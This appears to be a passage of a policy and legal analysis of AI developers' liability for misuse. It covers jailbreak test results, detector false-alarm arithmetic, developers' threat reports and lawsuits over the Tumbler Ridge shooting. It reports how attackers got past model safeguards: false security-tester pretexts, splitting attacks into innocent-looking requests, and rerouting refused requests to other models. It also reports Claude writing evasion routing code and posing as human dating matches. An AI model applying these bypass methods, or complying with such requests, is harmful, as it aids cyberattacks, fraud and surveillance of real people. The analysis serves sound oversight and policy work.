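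The other proposals also have problems with open weights. Shifting the burden of proof only for closed developers would give companies another reason to release their weights. Porcaro's rule would cover a business that hosts an open-weight model for others, but if an attacker ran the model at home, there might be no separate hosting provider to sue. The duties Lange proposes do not necessarily apply to models that users run themselves. Ball recognises that monitoring is often impossible after an open release and calls the solution unclear, but thinks that for now the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweigh the added risk.

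A certification body could set a separate standard for open releases. Instead of requiring monitoring, it could require the developer to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights if the tests show it is too dangerous. If open-weight developers could get the safe harbour without meeting such a standard, they would have the same legal protection as hosted developers but would not have to pay for monitoring.

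## What controlled tests show about safeguards and detectors

Courts deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, and certification bodies writing standards, need to know what good safeguards can achieve. Testers try to find out by attacking safeguards under controlled conditions. They distinguish a task-specific jailbreak, which gets help with one harmful task, from a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in an area such as hacking. A universal jailbreak is far more useful to an attacker, who only needs to find it once.

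### Hours and days of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by trying to break them. In June 2026 it tested the final version of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Within a few hours, AISI found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. It could not yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, and it was still trying when Anthropic released the model.

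AISI called these results interim. It warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the team had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Even so, the safeguards gave less protection against an expert who wanted some answers than against one who wanted the model to do the whole task. Anthropic had expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

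An earlier pair of tests shows how much safeguards have improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model give prohibited information about biological misuse about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. This took ten minutes on the first model, because a publicly known weakness worked. It took more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

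By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The better safeguards delayed its experts by most of a working day but did not stop them. How much that delay helps depends on monitoring. A provider that reviews suspicious accounts once a day could miss a seven-hour attack, while one that reviews them every hour would have several chances to close the account.

AISI's testers also work under different conditions than criminals do. When they examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave them its internal policy guidance, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so they could test individual parts of the system. A criminal would get none of this help and might lose their account before finishing, but they have no deadline and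 can wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak.

The hours therefore measure resistance under set conditions, not how often real attackers succeed or how much harm follows when they do. AISI also cautions that even when a model answers, the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, so the seven-hour figure is not typical. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some of this gap exists because developers can block a topic more easily when it has few innocent uses, unlike hacking, which has many. Davies also reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

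More capable models are not necessarily better protected. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. A developer whose model is easily jailbroken would therefore struggle to blame the state of the technology.

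### Filters in two stages

AISI attributes part of the improvement to extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These filters check conversations in real time and are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules that defines what they should block.

Anthropic has since used the same design for filters against hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which it released in September, describes two stages. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to the second stage, a larger, separate language model. This second model uses the probe's result and its own reading of the conversation to determine whether to block it. The design saves computing power because the larger model examines only suspicious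 traffic.

Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red teams. The company gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

Outside testers found these filters hard to beat. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from that model alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, which runs attack competitions, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. It got useful information on only two of the 200, both dual-use. Anthropic hired the first two firms and published all three results, so the results are weaker evidence than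 fully independent tests would be.

These results also seem to conflict with the red-team study described earlier, which found that Fable 5.1 had lost most of Fable 5's gain in resistance. In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, the two models were about equally resistant. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic's test covered hacking, where the company had invested most. When Anthropic also tested the models without the extra filters on harmful requests in 16 policy areas, the share of harmless answers fell from 96.9% for Fable 5 to 94.7% for Fable 5.1.

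With the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its own chat app, both versions scored about 99.5%. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.5% of these requests with Anthropic's instructions and on 5.3% without any instructions. The difference matters for deployers, who usually write their own instructions. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

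The filters also leave out some common crimes. In its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says its hacking filters do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although separate filters cover some of the excluded topics. A developer could therefore do very well in all these hacking tests while its model helped people write scam messages.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

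Results for the same safeguards can vary greatly with how much freedom the tester has. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside partner of Anthropic sent the model harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. AISI's testers, who could change their approach as they learned, got answers within hours. The two teams used different questions, so the comparison is not exact, but defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt.

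Automation makes attacks easier to adapt. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying to apply it to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The attempt produced some single answers and limited progress on agent tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

In Anthropic's own tests, the attacker could adapt to some extent. It was an AI model trained without the usual refusals, and it could send the target up to 400 messages and go back to try another approach whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

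Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a public competition that rewarded jailbreaks. By 5 June 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They had found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, and they could not automate attacks at scale or rewind a conversation after a block.

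A long run of failed attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the 100,000 attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed. With no successes, we could be 95% confident only that the success rate was below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, another 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. (These figures are our own calculation.) Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from one another and many try similar ideas, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

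In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports attacking four leading models under identical conditions with several hundred thousand automated prompts. It measured resistance by estimating how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

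| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all areas tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

*FAR.AI's estimates, July 2026.*

The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the two strongest models might be cheaper to break than the table suggests.

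The low prices are more informative than the high ones. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. It has proposed those defences as a minimum standard, and a victim's lawyer could argue that a developer who didn't meet it failed to take reasonable care. Meeting the standard would be weaker evidence in the developer's favour, since FAR.AI itself does not treat that as proof of security.

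Refusal training has also improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new wording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

### What the tests of Fable 5 missed

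Before Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic, AISI, the US government and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But later that month, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days. Anthropic said that one hacker's claimed jailbreak was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

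Researchers at Amazon also got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass did not contradict the pre-launch tests, since it was narrow and they had concentrated on universal jailbreaks. But it showed that a model can pass thousands of hours of testing and still have a weakness serious enough to alarm a government three days after release.

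Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This result comes from a fixed test of one known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block new ones. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters more cautiously than those of any earlier model. By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1, but its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

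The dispute led Anthropic to propose a jailbreak severity scale, which it is developing with other companies. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features. For example, getting a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

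Such a scale could help courts and regulators decide which reports a developer must act on quickly. But a developer that grades its own jailbreaks has an interest in calling them minor, so someone independent needs to check the grades. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Outsiders may struggle to verify such assurances. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

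### When misuse is rare

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when malicious conversations are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

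The table shows what happens when the provider changes the detector or adds a second check.

| Method | Malicious conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 99% of misuse instead of 95% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 80%, with 0.01% false alarms | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
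| Original detector, then a second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |

*Original calculation with invented rates. The second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 99% of the false alarms.*

Cutting false alarms greatly increases the share of flags that are real misuse, while catching more of the misuse barely changes it. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. A second check works better in this example, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the same technical vocabulary, the second will repeat most of the first one's false alarms.

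Human reviewers can provide that second check, but they cost money and read private conversations. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, to review everything the original detector flagged. Nearly all of that time would be spent reading innocent people's conversations. Reviewers who see 100 false alarms for every real case may also start dismissing flags too quickly.

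How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does with a flag. At the rate Anthropic reported, Fable 5's filters could flag up to 500,000 of 10 million sessions, but nobody has to review them, because a flag usually just switches the user to a weaker model. The same flag would be far too weak as evidence to justify closing someone's account or calling the police.

A duty to report every flag would therefore work badly. In the example, the police would receive about 105 innocent conversations for each malicious one. Human review would help, but even if reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent conversations and recognised 90% of the malicious ones, they would send the police about 186 reports, more than half of them about innocent people. A narrower duty to report only when trained staff concluded there was a credible threat of serious harm would produce fewer mistaken reports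 but miss some dangerous users.

These results depend heavily on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were malicious, almost half of the original detector's flags would be correct. Controlled tests can measure how often a detector makes each kind of mistake, but measuring how common misuse is requires records of real use.

### Following a user across requests

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. According to Anthropic, one involved only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing their target or overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working attack. In each of the other four, the testers completed a working attack using a second, less capable model for the critical steps.

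Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without help from Fable 5.1. That may be true of these tasks, but the test also showed a general limit of safeguards. A filter could not have blocked the individual requests without blocking the same requests from honest users. A monitor covering the whole sequence might have detected the plan, but it would have missed whatever the testers did with a second model from another provider.

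Developers are trying to give their detectors more context. OpenAI says that Astra's monitoring uses more context for users the company considers high-risk, and that Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests from them. OpenAI gives no figures for how much more misuse this catches. Anthropic hopes that storing logs for 30 days will help it recognise attacks spread over many requests and reduce false alarms.

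The earlier example shows why both might be possible. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and ten attackers produce all 100 malicious ones. The provider reviews an account only if the detector flags at least two of its conversations. If false alarms occur at random among innocent conversations, only about 45 innocent accounts will be reviewed, while all ten attackers almost certainly will be. The share of flags that are correct rises from under 1% to about 18%.

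However, false alarms are unlikely to be random. In an extreme case, they would all come from 1,000 security professionals whose every conversation triggers the detector. The provider would then review 1,000 innocent accounts to find ten attackers, and only 1% of its flags would be correct. These are also original calculations. So a provider that tracks users needs to know which of them have good reason to ask about hacking, in addition to making accounts hard to replace.

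Anthropic runs a programme that verifies security professionals and gives them access to models with looser safeguards. It could spare many of them repeated false alarms, but it would also make their accounts especially attractive to steal.

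## What developers' records of real misuse show

Controlled tests measure how well safeguards withstand people hired to break them, but the main sources on what criminals and spies do with AI models are the threat reports that developers publish about their own services. The developers choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens but poor evidence of how often it does.

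### A research centre run from Russia

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns. The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one ran a fake think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

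ChatGPT seems to have played a small part in the Russian campaign. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that local employees wrote much of the think tank's material, apparently without knowing who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI still put the campaign in Category 5 on a six-category scale of how far such operations spread, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

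Someone harmed by this campaign would have trouble proving causation, because even a perfect filter would have left most of it intact. The office work still helped investigators because the operators were describing their own activities, though they may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superior. One of the tricks they claimed dates from May 2026, so the campaign had probably been running for months when OpenAI announced the bans.

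### A hacktivist with stolen keys

In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with people's political opinions, details of party donors, and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search engine for the data and put it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

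The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that connect a customer's software to a model. The hacktivist's software scanned the internet for keys that customers had left exposed, then switched between them so that its traffic blended in with the owners'. Anthropic does not say how the campaign was discovered. The company stopped the activity and strengthened its safeguards, but the search engine was already online.

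Checking customers' identities would not have stopped this attacker, because the keys belonged to genuine customers. A provider would have to notice that an account's activity no longer matched its owner's usual behavior. Closing the account would cut off both the attacker and the owner, who is a victim.

### A blocked request and the platform behind it

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators still looked further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military institute.

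One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and hid the content by using a service that stored no data. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude then wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers from the virus research.

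Anthropic reports no harm and does not claim that the scientists intended any. The filter worked on the original request, but the ban achieved little because the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that stored no logs. This case supports Anthropic's argument for storing them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its members chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent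 two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers said they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic detected the attackers in mid-September 2025 because of their sustained activity. It gives no starting date, so outsiders cannot tell how long they had been active.

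Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, alerted victims where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic reported that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded and that the attackers had taken login details and other sensitive data. Evidence also suggested that they had passed their access to other teams. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

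Claude's mistakes limited the damage somewhat. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. These mistakes can hardly count as a safeguard, because they will disappear as models improve.

### What exposes an operation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The September report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic says it found two through "internal detections", which probably means automatic flags, and five through investigations by its staff. It found the other two after outside tips, one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner and one from OpenAI.

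The Wagner tip exposed a Russian operator who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The material aired daily on FM, and Anthropic rated the operation the most far-reaching of the eight influence operations it scored. OpenAI's tip led to a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic rated the least far-reaching of the eight. There are too few cases to tell which source finds the worst misuse, but the sources see different stages of an operation. Anthropic can watch an operation prepare its material but loses sight of it after publication, when journalists and researchers can start to notice it.

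Automatic flags work best when a request is openly harmful. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine in ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. The safeguards failed almost completely against a Chinese studio whose dating apps secretly used Claude to pose as human matches. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

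Most of the studio's accounts came from networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Signals such as shared connections or payment cards can reveal an operation without anyone reading a conversation, which makes them less intrusive than content review. However, they cannot be used to distinguish a scammer from someone who only wants access in a country where Claude is unavailable.

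Anthropic rarely states how long an operation lasted before it was caught, but some dates in the September report set a minimum.

| Operation | What the dates show | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | They used one stolen key for about three weeks | Attacks on several other organisations |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | The ban came at least 11 weeks after the sites posted near-identical articles | At least 8,913 articles |
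| Former editor at a Russian state outlet in Moldova | The ban came at least nine weeks after the election that the false stories preceded | Publication by several pro-Russian outlets |
| Dating apps with AI personas | They ran for at least two weeks | At least 25,000 people in conversation with the personas |
| Researcher planning experiments on bird flu | The work went on for several weeks | Thousands of messages |

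*Details from Anthropic. The 11-week and nine-week figures are original calculations, which assume that no ban came before 1 December 2025.*

Anthropic says it stopped the fake news sites "early", meaning before they had built a real audience. Eleven weeks may be early for propaganda with few readers, but hackers work much faster. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily review of logs would have been too late to protect either victim.

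### After the ban

Other operations have returned, as the biology platform did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban. In 2026, OpenAI closed accounts linked to a scam centre in Cambodia and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

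Attackers can also move to another model, and many already use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used several. The clearest example of switching involves distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but its safeguards hindered them. Anthropic then saw them switch to its older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The two-model game predicts this displacement.

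In other cases, the attacker no longer needs the hosted model once the tool is built, so monitoring has to catch the misuse during development. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a local AI model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban does not affect the system. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

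### Counting banned accounts

The most detailed published count covers hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the study included only those with enough detail to classify what the user had done.

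Some findings are encouraging for monitoring. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. A provider that catches someone writing malware may be able to act before there is a victim. But the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The increase could also reflect changes in which accounts had enough detail to be included.

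Counting attack techniques was a poor way to spot dangerous users. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the most dangerous attacker in the study, used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group differed from them because its software linked the techniques into a largely automatic attack. A monitor looking for unusual variety would probably have ranked GTG-1002 alongside much less serious attackers.

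The number of accounts also doesn't show how many attackers there are. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Conversely, a single account that resold access served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Total bans can therefore rise because misuse has grown, detection has improved or one organisation has opened thousands of accounts.

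A search over a fixed period can be more informative. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. If companies repeated such searches with the same method and reported how many accounts they examined, outsiders could see whether misuse was becoming more common.

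### Checking who gets access

Filters work poorly when honest and malicious users ask the same thing. Two of Anthropic's biology cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins or venoms, largely for medical purposes. The filter is designed to target known biological weapons, so it let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

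Under staged access, a developer gives a small, vetted group access to a dangerous ability before deciding whether to release it more widely. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public. In Project Glasswing, it is studying the hacking abilities of its most capable model before a wider release. For models already on sale, it relies on the Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for verified security professionals. OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber.

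Vetting and monitoring can make up for each other's weaknesses. Vetting reduces the number of strangers a provider has to watch, and monitoring can reveal that a trusted user has changed their behaviour or lost control of their account.

Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos or Fable models. This is some evidence that restrictions and stronger safeguards work, but it is limited because Mythos had few users and Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered, owing to its June launch and suspension. The bird flu case is stronger evidence. Filters on newer models confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have provided mostly clerical help.

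Restricting a model also gives criminals a reason to steal access to it. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes and failed, but it stole working API keys from one of its victims. The group also had a way around identity checks on other websites. It sent victims to a copy of the verification page, let them complete the real check and then took over the verified session. A developer that relies on a single check at sign-up would be vulnerable to the same method.

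Vetting also requires deciding whom to trust. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, so proof of employment would not have resolved Anthropic's concern. A strict rule based on country would have excluded that researcher, along with many scientists doing valuable vaccine work.

### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders have confirmed parts of these reports, mostly what happened in public. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. The case began with an investigation into AI-generated social media posts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers linked to the think tank said the affiliation was false. Their statements support OpenAI's description of the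 organisation as a fake, but not its claim that the operators were in Russia, which rests on account data only OpenAI holds.

Microsoft provided similar partial support in a hacking case. In July 2026, it reported on attackers who hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Anthropic later described the same method in its account of a Russian espionage group that used Claude. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but the information about what Claude contributed comes from Anthropic.

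The 2025 espionage report gave outsiders much less to check, because it named no victims and included no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. The September 2026 report includes such traces for many of its cases. It also discloses failures, including a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Admissions like this make the report more credible, but, like testing records, they could be used against the company in court.

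No company can count the misuse it failed to notice, but outside tips could support a rough estimate. Suppose outsiders report 100 operations, and the developer had already banned the accounts behind 40 of them. Its own methods would then seem to catch about 40% of the operations that outsiders notice. Anthropic had not identified the accounts behind either of the two tips in its September report, but this is weak evidence of its detection rate, because it would not have credited a tip for a case it had already solved. To make the estimate possible, developers would have to publish how many tips they receive and how many concern accounts they have already banned. Even then, the estimate would leave out misuse that no one notices.

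## Lawsuits over what developers knew

Developers choose what they publish about misuse, but a lawsuit can expose records they would rather keep private. The leading example follows a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, and their cases are the main test so far of whether a developer is liable for how it responds to what its monitoring finds.

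No judge has answered that question yet. Most of the public record consists of plaintiffs' complaints, which state what they hope to prove, and OpenAI's replies. These are good evidence of which legal theories lawyers think are worth trying, but weak evidence of what happened inside the company, except where the two sides agree.

### The banned account

Both sides agree that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account over conversations about gun violence, that human reviewers read the conversations, and that OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, that the systems had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to refer the case to the police. The memo predates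 the first lawsuits, so the plaintiffs' lawyers are not the only source for the debate.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account on the same device, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI said it did not know about this account until after the shooting (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

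On 10 February, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account.

### What the plaintiffs allege

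The families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman that month, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

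The plaintiffs say executives overruled experts in making that decision. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints blame Chris Lehane and the global affairs team he heads, which handles public relations. An amended complaint from December alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation.

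One of the September complaints makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet show directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and said the investigators report to Kwon. In a court filing of 6 December, OpenAI also denied that Altman took part or that the company was protecting its image.

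In an ordinary negligence claim, it may hardly matter who made the decision, because a company is generally liable for the carelessness of employees at every level. It matters much more for punitive damages, which California allows against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the malicious or oppressive conduct or approved it. The plaintiffs and OpenAI therefore have equally strong reasons to dispute whether senior leaders were responsible for the decision.

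### Credible but not imminent

OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral in June 2025. That does not necessarily contradict the plaintiffs' account, because investigators could have thought a threat credible without seeing any sign that an attack was close. The shooting happened eight months later. The harder question would then be whether it was reasonable to require imminence.

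A high threshold is defensible, since a low one would send many innocent users' conversations to the police. But someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot when it will happen. In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February 2026, OpenAI accepted this point and loosened its criteria. The table shows how OpenAI has described its criteria.

| Date | Threshold for telling the police |
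|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", which OpenAI "may" refer |
| February 2026 | A potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which OpenAI says it does refer |

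*From OpenAI's letter and published policies.*

Every version includes the word "imminent", so referrals depend largely on how staff interpret that word. OpenAI seems to interpret it more broadly now, since the letter says the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

The plaintiffs may not be able to make much use of that statement in court. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, they generally cannot use a company's later precaution to prove that it was negligent. The rule is meant to keep lawsuits from discouraging improvements. A judge could still admit such evidence for another purpose, for example if OpenAI claimed that it could not feasibly have used a broader threshold in 2025.

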